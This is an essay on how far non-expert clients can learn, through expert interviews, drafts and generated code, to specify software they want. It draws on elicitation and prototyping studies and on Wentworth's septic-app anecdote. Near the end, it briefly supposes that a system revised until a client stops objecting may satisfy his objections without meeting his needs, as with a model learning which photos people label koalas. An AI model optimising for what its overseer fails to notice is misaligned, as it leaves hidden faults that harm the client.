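# Whether non-experts can learn enough from experts to specify what they want

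## The client, the expert and what the client does not know

People who hire architects, lawyers or programmers have to say what they want before the work can start, which is difficult when the answer depends on a field they do not know. The programmer Joel Spolsky wrote in *The Iceberg Secret, Revealed* (Joel on Software, 2002) that overruns and failures on custom software nearly always happen because the customer "didn't know what they wanted". Clients usually try to solve this by talking it through with the expert, but people disagree about how much that helps.

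John Wentworth (2023) gives a small example in the comments to *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*. His uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to make a simple app for keeping track of customers. Wentworth calls the result a slow, buggy mess.

Another commenter, Simon Fischer, objected that nobody needs to write code to see that a program is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, and said that his uncle had noticed both problems but probably not how bad the app was compared with what a competent developer could have produced. In Wentworth's view, it takes some ability to code to tell a competent developer from an incompetent one. Without it, his uncle would have had to pay each candidate to build the whole app before finding out whether that candidate was any good, and he could not afford to keep doing that. Fischer thought this obstacle was too practical to support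 a general claim about delegation. The case is also a single second-hand anecdote, and Wentworth does not say what his uncle asked for or whether the programmer asked him anything.

The uncle in this example is the client, the person who wants something done and lacks the knowledge to do it. The programmer is the expert, the person who has that knowledge, though this programmer's expertise may be limited. In other cases the expert is an AI system. A requirement is a condition the app must meet to serve the uncle well, whether or not he has stated it. The specification is the set of stated requirements that the programmer works from. A course page, Aalto University's *Software Engineering with AI Assistance*, describes specification work as turning a vague request into something concrete enough to build and to verify, so if the specification omits something, the programmer does not build it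 and nobody checks for it.

Trade advice tends to treat such gaps as a shortage of detail. Khorkov (2017), in *From Idea To Development*, imagines a reader who describes an app to a developer in too little detail and finds that the first version is not what he wanted. Khorkov recommends writing short accounts of what each user will do, sketching the screens simply, and mapping how they connect. This helps clients who know the details but have not supplied them, though requirements are also left out for other reasons.

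### Four kinds of missing requirement

The four examples below are invented. They use the uncle's business for convenience, and nothing in Wentworth's account suggests that the real app had these defects.

Suppose some of the uncle's customers have two septic tanks. He has known this for decades, and it does not occur to him to mention it. The programmer, who may never have thought about septic tanks, leaves room for only one in each customer's record. Within a week the office staff are recording second tanks in the notes field, where the app will not pick them up to send pumping reminders. A requirement that the client knows but does not think to state is called a tacit requirement.

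The daily list of jobs goes wrong in another way. If asked beforehand how the list should look, the uncle will say that it should show the day's jobs. He has never had to decide whether he would rather see them by appointment time or by road, and he will decide when he sees a list that annoys him. This is an unformed preference, one that the client settles only on seeing a concrete option. *The Human at the Console*, a chapter of the online book *An Unverifiable World*, makes the general point that pinning down a requirement before building assumes that the requirement already exists as a definite thing.

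Part of the difficulty can be vocabulary. Spolsky imagines a newly rich client who tells an architect to make his kitchen as cool as one he has seen on television. The client would be happy with a particular make of stove, but he could not have asked for it because he has never heard of it. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) describes a harder case. He says he could not write down any test that would pick out the best refrigerator for him by his long-term values, because neither what he says he values nor what he chooses quite matches them. He would still have this problem if he saw the refrigerator in person.

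Now suppose that the phone has no signal at some remote sites. The uncle knows this from having been there, but he doesn't know that an app which fetches its records from a distant server will show him nothing at those sites. The programmer knows how such apps work but doesn't know about the missing signal, and neither has a particular reason to suspect what the other knows. If the programmer explained the problem, which would take one sentence, the uncle would ask for an app that keeps a copy of the records on the phone. He would then learn that this costs more, because someone has to decide what happens when the office and a driver change the same record on the same afternoon. An unknown consequence, as in this example, is a fact from the expert's field that would change the client's request as soon as the expert explained it.

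Finally, suppose that anyone who types in the right web address can read the customer records, including names, addresses and perhaps the code for a gate. The app still works, and the uncle could use it every day for ten years without seeing anything wrong. This is a hidden fault, a defect that harms the client but which the client would not recognise even when using the result. Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Software has plenty of room for hidden faults. Spolsky reckons that the visible interface takes about a tenth of the programming work, and says that non-programmers do not understand this.

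The boundaries between the kinds depend on what the client knows. If someone shows the uncle his customers' records on a stranger's screen, the fault is no longer hidden from him, and he will object at once. Some cases fall in between. Wentworth describes sitting at a desk until his neck gets sore. He feels the harm, but only late, and he has to do some investigating to trace it to the angle of his gaze at the screen.

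### Specifying, choosing an expert and checking

None of the four kinds quite covers what the uncle noticed. Every client wants an app that is quick and does not break, and every programmer knows this without asking. Wentworth attributes the trouble largely to the choice of programmer. Choosing an expert, saying what one wants and checking the finished work are separate tasks, but arguments about delegation often shift from one to another.

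Non-experts can struggle to tell which experts are good. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* Wentworth quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, "if you're not a hacker, you can't tell who the good hackers are." Graham describes a similar problem, the design paradox, in which a company whose managers have no taste cannot hire a good designer, because judging a portfolio takes taste and awards mostly follow fashion and connections. Money does not obviously help. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* Wentworth supposes that someone knows how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years. Jeff Bezos could pay, but he could not tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know. Philosophers call the general difficulty the novice/expert problem. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*,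 observes that people have to turn to experts for advice because nobody has the time, and many lack the capacity, to become expert in more than a few fields.

A client who can at least judge the finished work can get round this by hiring one programmer after another until one delivers a good app. If a fraction *p* of the available programmers are competent and each attempt costs *c*, a client who picks at random will pay *c*/*p* on average to get a good app. With invented figures of one competent programmer in four and $20,000 per attempt, a customer-list app would cost $80,000 on average. The uncle is in this position, and the calculation assumes that he would recognise a good app when he got it.

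DirectedEvolution, a pseudonymous commenter in the same thread, suggested that the uncle's mistake was paying for effort. Had he offered a bounty for a satisfactory app, the programmers would have borne the cost of failed attempts. A bounty is meant to get round the problem of choosing an expert, but it requires a description of a satisfactory app, and DirectedEvolution doubted that the uncle could have given one. DirectedEvolution conceded that wages have an advantage here, since an employer who pays by the month can start with incomplete requirements and adjust them while watching the product take shape.

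A client may be able to specify something without being able to check it, or the reverse. The uncle cannot say how the daily list should look, but he can tell at a glance whether he likes the one in front of him. DirectedEvolution gives the example of the Apollo 11 mission, which was very hard to engineer, although anyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the moon and come home. The uncle can also say in one sentence that only his staff may read the customer records, but he has no way to find out whether that is true.

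A client who uses tools to check an expert's work still has to specify what he wants. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a contributor describes a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. The client wants to know whether it does what he wants and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools, which check by mathematical proof that code meets a stated condition, are meant to answer both questions. But writing the condition in the tool's language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and the client may not understand what he wants well enough to write it.

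Fischer and Wentworth reached much the same conclusion from theory. Fischer had brought up computational complexity, the mathematical study of how much work a problem takes. Most researchers in that field believe that many problems have answers that are far easier to check than to find. Wentworth replied that the theory starts from a formal statement of the problem. It therefore leaves out what he considers the usual obstacles in practice, which are getting the specification to match what the client wants and getting the two parties to understand each other. Fischer mostly agreed. He thought the difficulty with handing over alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, was that nobody can yet specify or verify a solution.

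### The question and two answers

How far can conversation with an expert, including questions, explanations and drafts, close the gap between the requirements and the specification? Drawing requirements out of a client is called elicitation. During a long talk, an earnest programmer may work out what the client needs, including things that neither of them had thought of at the start. But the client may also come away sure that the proposed app is wrong and no better able to ask for the right one. People who have to judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do are in the client's position, so the example of a septic business's customer list is used in an argument about AI.

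In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck whenever people delegate thinking that they could not do themselves. He illustrates this with a comedy sketch, "The Expert", in which clients ask for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert spends a minute explaining that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Such a client does not know what she needs, what to ask or which requests are coherent. She and the expert may both wrongly believe that they have understood each other. Wentworth adds that the client often does not discover the failure afterwards, so she cannot correct it on the next attempt. He would prefer the client to learn some of the expert's field, and he thinks that even partial knowledge helps.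 He presents these problems as the default, allows for exceptions, and considers mediocre results more common than total failure.

On the opposing view, clients and experts work these things out by talking. Jonathan Paulson points out that most white-collar jobs consist of thinking done for somebody else, and that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, says in the same thread that non-experts work productively with experts all the time, and that the sketch is a parody. DirectedEvolution blames the people in the sketch, saying that the expert quibbles over the clients' wording when he could be finding out what they want, and that they already have a good method, which is to look at drawings, propose changes and repeat. Spolsky does not fully agree with either side. He is as pessimistic as Wentworth about what clients know,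 and tells programmers to stop expecting them ever to know what they want. But he does not want the customer involved in every decision either. He says the expert must study the client's business and design something that solves the client's problem, and he expects the client to end up pleased, though a little surprised.

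## What an expert's questions can bring out

Joel Spolsky wants the expert to study the client's business before designing anything, and much of that study is asking questions. On larger software projects, a requirements analyst interviews the client and writes the specification for the programmers, but on a job the size of the septic app, one person does both the analysis and the programming.

*Requirements*, a textbook chapter on working out what users need, gives an invented example. Jess, who maintains a simulator, gets an email from a user who wants to add notes to some data. Before writing any code, she sends back five questions. She learns that the notes are short labels the user shares with other people, that nobody needs to search them, and that users must be able to change them but don't need to keep the old versions. Her last question is who sees the result and what they do with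 it, and she learns that the notes go into a report for a regulatory agency.

Two of the five answers changed the job. Users share the notes, so Jess has to control who can see what, which turns an afternoon's work into two weeks of work. A regulator reads the report, so the program needs an audit log, a record of who did what and when. The user had not asked for one because they did not know software could provide it. The need for a log also casts doubt on the user's earlier answer that nobody needs old versions, so Jess may have to ask that question again.

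### An interview step by step

Suppose that the programmer sits down with Wentworth's uncle in the same way. The details are again invented.

The programmer starts by asking for an open account of what happened at work yesterday, from the first phone call until the last truck came back, rather than asking what features the app should have. *Requirements* similarly advises asking about problems ("What takes the most time?") and leaving solutions for later. The uncle mentions that a driver parked at a farm at the far end of a valley and rang the office for the gate code. He would never have put this on a list of requirements, but the programmer knows that the app will fetch its records from a distant server, and can now ask whether phones work out there. The open account is the best chance of catching an unknown consequence, because it brings out facts whose importance only the expert can see.

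People telling such a story mostly describe the normal case, so the programmer asks about exceptions, such as when a job last went wrong or what the office does if nobody is home. *Requirements* recommends asking how often a problem happens and what the user does instead. The second question is useful because workarounds tend to show where the official procedure does not fit. The programmer might also ask to see the messiest customer card in the drawer. If it has a second tank squeezed into the margin, he has found a tacit requirement without knowing anything about septic tanks.

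Next the programmer restates what he has heard in his own words: "Each customer has one address, and the app sends a reminder three years after the last pumping." The uncle might have said the same sentence, but by "customer" he means whoever pays the bill, and one landlord pays for six houses. The programmer means a household. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) found that ambiguity in requirements interviews often helps the analyst discover tacit knowledge. When an analyst notices that a word could mean two things, he has found a place where the client knows something he doesn't. For the same reason, the programmer should keep the uncle's original wording in his notes. *Requirements* tells interviewers to write down what people say, not what they should have said.

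The uncle then has to correct the restatement, which he can do only if he understands it. Clients sometimes agree to a restatement because it sounds competent. The programmer can guard against this by asking about an awkward case, such as how many reminders the landlord should get.

Correction works well for tacit requirements, since the uncle knows the right answer once he sees a wrong one. It is less reliable for unformed preferences. If the programmer asks whether the daily list should go by appointment time or by road, the uncle will answer, but he may be guessing, and a draft would test the guess better. For hidden faults, asking who may read the customer records can put that requirement into the specification, but the uncle still cannot check that the app meets it.

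### Why clients leave things out

Even careful clients leave things out. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013) point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that people communicate efficiently because they do not spell everything out. This works as long as both sides share an understanding of what they leave unsaid. When the uncle tells his office manager to book the Hendersons, she knows that he means both tanks, and in the morning, because of the dogs. He talks to the programmer the same way. The programmer has none of this background, but neither of them notices, because the instruction made sense to both.

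*Unknown knowns* (2011), a one-page paper on the same subject, gives four reasons why clients don't convey what they know. They may withhold it deliberately for some advantage, not realise that it is valuable, try to share it but fail to put it into words, or not realise that they know it.

These call for different remedies. An office manager who suspects that the app will replace her may keep quiet about how she arranges the schedule. Asking her more questions will not help much, but a driver might explain it. The second tank is a case of unrecognised value, and questions about exceptions are good at finding those. The uncle can tell by looking at a yard whether the truck will get in, but if asked how, he says you just know, so the programmer would learn more by riding along. The uncle may also have always booked the low-lying properties before the wet season without thinking of it as a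 rule. An interview probably would not reveal that pattern, but someone who looked for it in ten years of old appointment books would find it.

In *Requirements elicitation*, Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) reviewed research on elicitation according to how much was already known about the requirements. They also drew on a theory of common ground, the assumptions that people in a conversation can count on each other to share. In their conference slides, they call elicitation a mature area whose basic techniques people understand, including interviews, workshops, prototypes and directly observing people at work. They still list tacit knowledge, social and political issues, and the ambiguity of ordinary language as acknowledged problems.

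### How much an interview recovers

In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo measured how much analysts learned from interviewing a client. Two people played the clients and had memorised the answers, so the researchers knew what there was to find. The analysts were fourteen master's students in software engineering in Madrid. Each had about 30 minutes for an open interview and then 90 minutes to write a report. One of the researchers compared the reports with a list of 50 to 54 concepts, processes and requirements in the problem. One requirement, for a battery-recycling machine, was an option for entering the recycling batch of the batteries on each delivery note.

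The main question was whether already knowing the client's field helps an analyst. Every student did one interview on a familiar subject, a text-messaging app, and one on an unfamiliar subject, the battery recycling machine. Three months later, after a 40-hour course on requirements, 12 of them did two more interviews, one about stock trading (meant to be unfamiliar) and one about university enrolment (familiar). A thirteenth did only the enrolment interview. The figures below are the average shares of the listed elements that appeared in the students' reports.

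| Problem | Client A, in English | Client B, in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging app (familiar), before the course | 28% | 48% |
| Battery recycling (unfamiliar), before the course | 25% | 51% |
| Stock trading (unfamiliar), after the course | 40% | 62% |
| University enrolment (familiar), after the course | 46% | 85% |

Before the course, students reported between a quarter and half of what the client could have told them, even though the researchers had deliberately kept the problems simple. Students missed some concepts more often than others. In the messaging problem, one of the ten concepts appeared in all 14 students' reports and another appeared in only one.

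Knowing the field had no statistically significant effect in either round of interviews alone. When Aranda and colleagues analysed both rounds together, they found an advantage of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 12.0), or roughly four more elements on a list of about 52. The course was associated with a gain of 20.9 points, or about eleven elements, and talking to client B instead of client A was associated with a gain of 26.7 points, or about fourteen elements.

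The two larger effects could have more than one cause. Client A gave interviews in English, a second language for him and for all but one of the students who spoke to him, while B and his students spoke their native Spanish, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the client from the effect of the language. There was also no comparison group of students who skipped the course, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Students tended to do better in the second interview of each pair, even though the two were only days apart. The man who played client A also taught the course.

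One weakness of the measured effect of knowledge is that 10 of the 13 students said they were familiar with stock trading. A second analysis, using the students' own familiarity ratings, still found a positive effect.

Knowing the client's field helps less than one might expect. In a study by Hadar and colleagues that Aranda and colleagues review, students who knew the field asked more specific questions, which ought to be an advantage. But people who know a field may also fill in answers for themselves. A programmer who has already built an app for a plumber, for example, might never ask the uncle what he means by "customer". Aranda and colleagues mention a survey in which customers complained that analysts who know the field make assumptions about what is needed. In their own experiment, interviews averaged about 24 minutes on familiar problems and 30 on unfamiliar ones. That fits the idea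 that the students asked less when they thought they knew the answers, although the experiment was not designed to test it.

A real client might do better or worse than these two actors. They answered fully and correctly but volunteered nothing beyond what the students asked, whereas the uncle would probably ramble, which is useful. But they had studied a complete written description, so they had no unformed preferences and no trouble finding words. They also told students that questions about non-functional requirements, such as how fast or secure the system must be, were not relevant. The experiment therefore left out those requirements, even though the uncle's real app was slow and buggy.

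### Set questions, and people who know nothing about the subject

A list of questions is one part of an interviewer's skill that is easy to pass on. Browne and Rogich (2001), in *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, compared several ways of prompting users. One was the reporter's list of who, what, when, where, how and why. Another took its questions from a theory of how people organise knowledge. Browne and Rogich designed a third, which combined substantive prompts about the content of the work with procedural prompts that guide how the user remembers and explains it. Pitts and Browne (2007), in *Improving requirements elicitation*, then tested procedural prompts in an experiment. Read and colleagues, in *Generating users stories in groups with prompts*, cite that experiment as evidence that prompting is effective in elicitation.

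The uncle could answer all six questions on the reporter's list truthfully without mentioning a second tank. Asking "can you think of a customer for whom that would not work?" is more likely to bring it up. The programmer can ask this about any business without studying the client's field.

Interviewing also seems to be a separate skill from programming. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (Aranda, Dieste and colleagues, 2023) reports 12 quasi-experiments (comparisons without random assignment) with 124 people, again using open interviews. Interviewing experience had a positive effect, software development experience had no effect, and general professional experience had a moderate negative effect. A client who chooses a programmer for their long experience may therefore not get someone who asks good questions.

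An old idea in software is that ignorance of the client's field can be an asset. At a NATO conference in 1969, a speaker named Burkinshaw recommended getting "some intelligent ignoramus" to read the documentation and try the system, because such a person finds where essential information is missing. He added that intelligent people do not stay ignorant for long. Niknafs and Berry, in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, tested a version of this idea on 40 teams of three. Each team heard a half-hour lecture on text that mixes right-to-left and left-to-right writing, such as Hebrew with English terms in it, and then had half an hour to think of requirements for a word processor that could handle such text. In ten of the teams all three members already knew the subject, in ten two did, in ten one did, and in ten none did.

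Teams with no prior knowledge of the subject produced the most ideas, averaging 31.9 against 23.5 for teams in which everyone knew the subject. But they produced fewer relevant ideas, 8.2 against 10.3. Neither the mixed teams nor those without prior knowledge differed from the others by a statistically significant amount on any measure. Education in computing did matter, but it was very unevenly spread across the teams. All three members of every team without prior knowledge were computing students, while the knowledgeable teams averaged one each.

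Niknafs and Berry nevertheless conclude that adding someone who is ignorant of the field but trained in computing makes a team more effective. Their first experiment, in which all the participants were computing students, gave this some support, but the combined data did not. They suggest repeating the second experiment with computing students only. No client took part, so the experiment is about what experts think of by themselves. An ignorant interviewer could still be useful for asking a client questions that a better-informed colleague would find embarrassing, but the experiment did not test this.

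### Which questions are worth asking

Aranda and colleagues counted every element equally, and Niknafs and Berry counted ideas. That is reasonable in an experiment, but an interviewer with an hour has to choose which questions to ask, and some requirements matter much more than others.

An expert can narrow down many possible specifications with a few questions. Suppose the programmer has eight in mind and thinks each is equally likely to be right. A yes/no question that splits them evenly leaves four, whatever the uncle answers. A second such question leaves two, and a third leaves one. Two questions could not guarantee a single specification, because two yes/no answers have only four possible combinations. In general, *n* such answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ specifications, so ten can distinguish up to 1,024 and twenty about a million.

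The programmer can therefore narrow down a huge number of possible apps with relatively few questions. Ten independent yes/no features make 1,024 different apps, but ten questions are enough to choose among them if he knows which ten to ask.

A question narrows things less when the programmer can nearly predict the answer. Information theory measures the expected narrowing in bits, where one bit is the yield of a yes/no question with even odds. If the probability of a "yes" is *p*, the yield is

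H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

For a question with a 90% chance of a "yes", the expected information is 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47 bits. An interviewer who wanted the most information from each question would look for those with closest to a 50% chance of a "yes".

He would then spend a lot of time on colours. The uncle may be equally likely to want a blue or a green heading, in which case his answer gives a full bit of information. But if the programmer guesses, he will be wrong half the time, and changing the heading later might cost $40, so asking saves $20 on average.

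Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the county requires a signed disposal record for every truckload, and that an app without these records would cost the business $50,000 in fines and rebuilding. A question about this yields only about 0.14 bits of information, since the answer is almost certainly no, but it is worth up to 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000, fifty times as much as the question about the heading.

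The $1,000 is an upper limit. It assumes that the uncle will give the right answer and that meeting the requirement costs nothing once he has. More generally, let *r* be the chance that the question brings out the requirement if it exists, *L* the loss from missing it and *b* the cost of building it in from the start. With *p* now the chance that the requirement exists, the question is worth asking if it costs less than

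*r* × *p* × (*L* − *b*).

If the disposal records would add $10,000 to the price of the app, and the uncle has only an even chance of thinking of the county's rule when asked, the value of asking falls to 0.5 × 0.02 × $40,000 = $400, which is still a lot for a question that takes five minutes.

By the same calculation, the programmer should skip some questions. Asking about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $50,000 loss is worth at most $5. He could think up several hundred such questions, and the uncle would stop paying attention long before the end. So it makes sense to start with whatever would be most expensive to discover late, which usually means laws, money, safety, and anything that would force the programmer to rebuild the app from scratch. Jess's last question, about who sees the result and what they do with it, is a good one by this standard, even though the answer will usually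 be dull.

### Questions nobody thinks to ask

Assigning the 2% in the last example required knowing about disposal records. A programmer who has never heard of them assigns them no probability at all, because they aren't on his list of questions, and no method of ranking that list will add them.

Professionals sometimes do not know what to ask, whether about the client's field or their own. In *An Approach That Stimulates Architectural Thinking during Requirements Elicitation*, Anish, Daneva and colleagues describe outsourcing projects in which the analysts know the client's business well enough but do not know what to ask about a system's architecture, its underlying structure. Their specifications often lack details that the software architects need and that the client could perhaps have supplied if asked. Sutcliffe and Sawyer close *Requirements elicitation* with the "unknown unknown",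 a requirement that neither side knows of, which they call the most difficult question of all.

Open questions partly solve this problem because they have no fixed list of answers. If the programmer asks the uncle to describe a driver's day, the uncle may mention that the driver hands in a pink slip at the treatment plant before coming home. That helps only if the programmer wonders what the slip is for. If he lets it pass and later asks, as a careful programmer might, whether the business has any regulatory reporting requirements, the uncle may well say no, because he has never thought of the pink slips as reporting.

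## What a client learns from seeing a draft

An interview works only if the programmer thinks of the right question and the client can imagine an app that doesn't exist yet. A draft makes both less necessary. Wentworth's uncle could only guess how he would like his daily list of jobs to look, but if the programmer shows him a list, he can compare it with his own working day and object to whatever doesn't fit. He doesn't need to know programming to do this, and he may object to something the programmer never thought to ask about.

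### Two rounds of drafts

Suppose the programmer spends two days on a first draft. It has only a few screens, but they show the details of forty real customers, copied from the cards in the uncle's drawer, and next Tuesday's jobs in order of appointment time.

The uncle reads down the list and stops at the Hendersons, who are listed for two in the afternoon with one tank. They have two tanks, and nobody goes there in the afternoon because of the dogs. These are tacit requirements, and he would probably have missed them if the programmer had used made-up customers, because he couldn't have spotted mistakes in their details. Then he notices that the list would send the driver across the county three times before lunch, and he asks for it to be sorted by road.

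For the second draft, the programmer adds the extra tank, sorts the jobs by road, and puts the app on a driver's phone and the office computer for three days. The driver likes it, but the office manager doesn't, because she has to hunt for the name when a customer rings to ask what time the truck is coming. The uncle decides that drivers should see the jobs by road and the office should see them by time. In the interview he would have picked one, because the programmer gave him only those two options.

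On the third day, the driver opens the app at the farthest farm in the valley and gets a blank screen. The uncle now knows that he needs records stored on the phone, and nobody had to explain servers to him. He learned this only because the draft fetched its records from a distant server and someone took it to the farm, since the problem would not have appeared on the programmer's laptop.

Neither round gives the uncle any reason to suspect the hidden fault that lets strangers read his customer records. The county's disposal records don't come up in either round. He would object to a wrong date in a box for disposal records, but the draft has no such box, and people notice omissions less easily than errors.

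### Where the practice comes from

Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, gave the best-known argument for working this way in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). "The client does not know what he wants," he wrote, and usually does not know which questions need answers. He thought even a request to make the new system work like the old paper one was too simple, because nobody ever wants exactly that. He also claimed that a client, even with a software engineer's help, cannot specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

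One of his reasons is that software is hard to picture. An architect's client can look at a floor plan and see that a room has no door. Programmers have no equivalent drawing, because it takes several overlapping diagrams to show what happens in what order, which part depends on which, and so on. People also find it hard to imagine from a description how a program will behave.

Brooks therefore wanted programmers to build prototypes, which perform the main functions of the intended system so that the client can try them out. He also wanted them to grow software in increments, an idea he credited to the computer scientist Harlan Mills. The programmer first gets a program running with empty stand-ins for all its parts, then fills in the parts one at a time, so there is always a working program to show the client. Brooks thought buyers were wrong to assume that they could specify satisfactory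 software in advance, take bids and have the winner build it, and that this mistake caused many of the problems with buying software.

By his own description, though, a prototype usually doesn't handle exceptions or invalid input, so a client who approves one has approved only the normal case. The uncle's two-tank customers are exceptions, and he caught them only because the programmer had copied real cards.

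### Teams that prototyped and teams that specified

In 1982, Barry Boehm, T. E. Gray and Thomas Seewaldt compared writing specifications with building a prototype at the University of California, Los Angeles. Seven teams of two or three students had ten weeks to build the same program, an interactive version of Boehm's formula for estimating software costs. Four teams wrote a requirements specification and a design specification before they wrote the program. The other three had to have a working prototype by the midpoint. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984) reported that the prototyping teams' products performed about as well overall as the other teams' products, with about 40% less code and 45% less effort.

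*Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) gives the detailed averages alongside those from a partial replication at Aalborg University in 1990. In the replication, two teams used Boehm's spiral model, a mixed method in which a team repeatedly identifies the project's biggest risk and then chooses a prototype or a specification to reduce it. In both experiments, the researchers themselves scored the finished programs from 0 to 10.

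| | Specifying teams, 1982 | Prototyping teams, 1982 | Mixed-method teams, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |

The overall scores in 1982 were almost equal, but the prototyping teams' programs were easier to use, did less and handled errors less well. Kwan and Berry's review of such studies, *Specify First or Build First?*, describes a difference in attitude that may explain part of this. When someone proposed a new feature, a specifying team would cheerfully add another sentence to the document, while a prototyping team would promise to add the feature if there was time.

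Other explanations are possible. The prototyping teams averaged 53 months of programming experience against the specifying teams' 36, and 18 months against 7 in the language they used. The specifying teams also spent some of their extra hours writing the two documents. Kwan and Berry point out that the job was mostly designing a user interface, which suits prototyping.

A more basic limitation for the uncle's purposes is that nobody in the experiment was a client who lacked the expert's knowledge. The formula came from Boehm's textbook, and the course leaders gave the teams feedback. The experiment compares two ways for programmers to work and provides little evidence about what a client learns.

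The Aalborg teams scored higher on everything, but they had graphical workstations and fewer other courses to attend, and they had helped design the experiment. Two of the three people who scored their programs had also supervised the teams. Mathiassen and colleagues say that the absolute figures are hard to compare and that there were too few teams to reach a firm conclusion.

Evidence from companies points the same way, but has its own weaknesses. Kwan and Berry describe a study by MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti of 29 products from 17 internet software companies. Products that got market feedback earlier tended to receive higher ratings from a panel of 14 industry observers, but the companies reported the timing of that feedback themselves, in questionnaires they completed afterwards. In a later study of 29 projects, MacCormack and other colleagues found that early prototypes were associated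 with fewer defects reported by customers. Customers can report only the defects they notice, so that study could not have detected a difference in hidden faults. Kwan and Berry conclude that there are too few studies to generalize.

The client's reaction also may not be what makes prototypes work. Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, suggested that writing a specification first and building a prototype first both succeed because programmers are thinking the problem through for the second time when they write the real program. If so, a programmer might gain a lot from building a draft and throwing it away without showing it to anyone.

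One case in the review fits both explanations. Berry was the customer for a drawing program, and asked the developer, Lihua Ou, to write its user manual before the program. She went through eleven versions in nearly five months, and some revisions corrected large misunderstandings between them. She then wrote and tested the program in 3.4 months instead of the six she had planned, and finished on time. A manual is a kind of draft, since a customer can read it, imagine using the program, and object. But Berry is a software researcher who had already used prototypes that earlier students had built, so he knew what he wanted much better than most clients do.

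### The argument about the README

Every round of drafts used to take a programmer's time. If a machine can write a whole program for almost nothing, the client could perhaps skip the drafts and try finished versions until they find one that suits them.

In a discussion of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, a commenter suggested training a system on pairs of programs and their README files, the short texts in which programmers describe what a program does. Someone could then write a README and get the program. Wentworth replied by imagining a person who picks a README at random and asks a human programmer to write code that does what it describes. He said developers generally agree that building from a specification in a single step, without feedback, works very badly.

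The commenter answered that a client who dislikes the result can change the README and run the system again. On this view, the single-step method fails because human programmers are slow and expensive, and because clients don't always know precisely what they want. Trying intermediate versions helps clients find out, but if a final version costs nothing, they may as well try that.

Wentworth and the commenter disagreed less than it seemed. Wentworth criticised a process without feedback, and the commenter proposed adding feedback. Neither expected the first README to be good enough. The commenter was also right that cheap generation changes what a client can afford. The uncle could not afford to keep paying programmers for whole apps, but he could run a program generator twenty times.

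How much that would help him depends on which faults he notices. Suppose that he notices any given fault with probability *d* each time he tries a version, and that the next version fixes whatever he noticed. After *n* versions, the share of the original faults that remains is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If a client has an even chance of noticing a fault each time he sees a version, about 3% of such faults remain after five versions. If the chance is one in twenty, 77% remain after five versions and 36% after twenty. Faults he would never notice all remain, however many versions he tries. These figures are too low, because someone who has overlooked a fault once will probably overlook it again. They also ignore new faults, which a freshly generated program may well have, perhaps in a part that worked before.

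The generator can write an app in two minutes, but trying the app out still takes time. The uncle found out about the office manager's problem and the blank screen by having two employees use the app for three days, and that trial would have taken just as long however quickly the app was written. Lahiri (2026) observes in *Intent Formalization* that professional programming has a similar problem, because AI systems now produce code faster than people can review it.

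Revising until the client stops complaining is also risky. Wentworth argued in the same discussion that a powerful enough system trained on labelled photographs would learn to predict which ones people label as koalas, which is not quite the same as learning what a koala is. Similarly, a client who keeps rerunning the generator will end up with an app he doesn't object to, either because it is the app he needs or because he can't see its faults.

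### Approving small examples

If the client's attention is the main constraint, it makes sense to show them small, well-chosen pieces of behaviour instead of whole programs. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of the 2, or 1, 3, 4, removing both. A client who has not noticed the ambiguity can still say which result is right. The uncle could answer the same sort of question about the landlord with six houses: "If all six are due in May, the app sends him one letter. Is that right?"

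Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, built TiCoder, a system that finds such questions automatically. The user describes a function, and a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each pairing an input with an output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, picks a test on which the candidates disagree, and asks the user whether the output is right. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and can repeat the process.

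TiCoder chooses a test by counting how many candidates pass it and how many fail, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. If one of three candidates passes a test and two fail it, the test scores 1/2. An even split scores 1, and a test that every candidate passes scores 0. The yes/no questions that halve a programmer's list of possible specifications work on the same idea, and both methods ignore how much each answer matters. TiCoder's method also cannot expose a mistake that all the candidates share. If every version of the uncle's app left room for only one tank, they would all fail a test that added a second, so TiCoder would have no basis for choosing that test.

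Lahiri and colleagues first tested the method without people. The system answered its own questions from a correct program, which simulated a user who always answers correctly. With one to five questions, the share of problems on which the system's first suggestion was correct rose by 22 to 38 percentage points on one standard set of programming problems and by 25 to 54 points on another.

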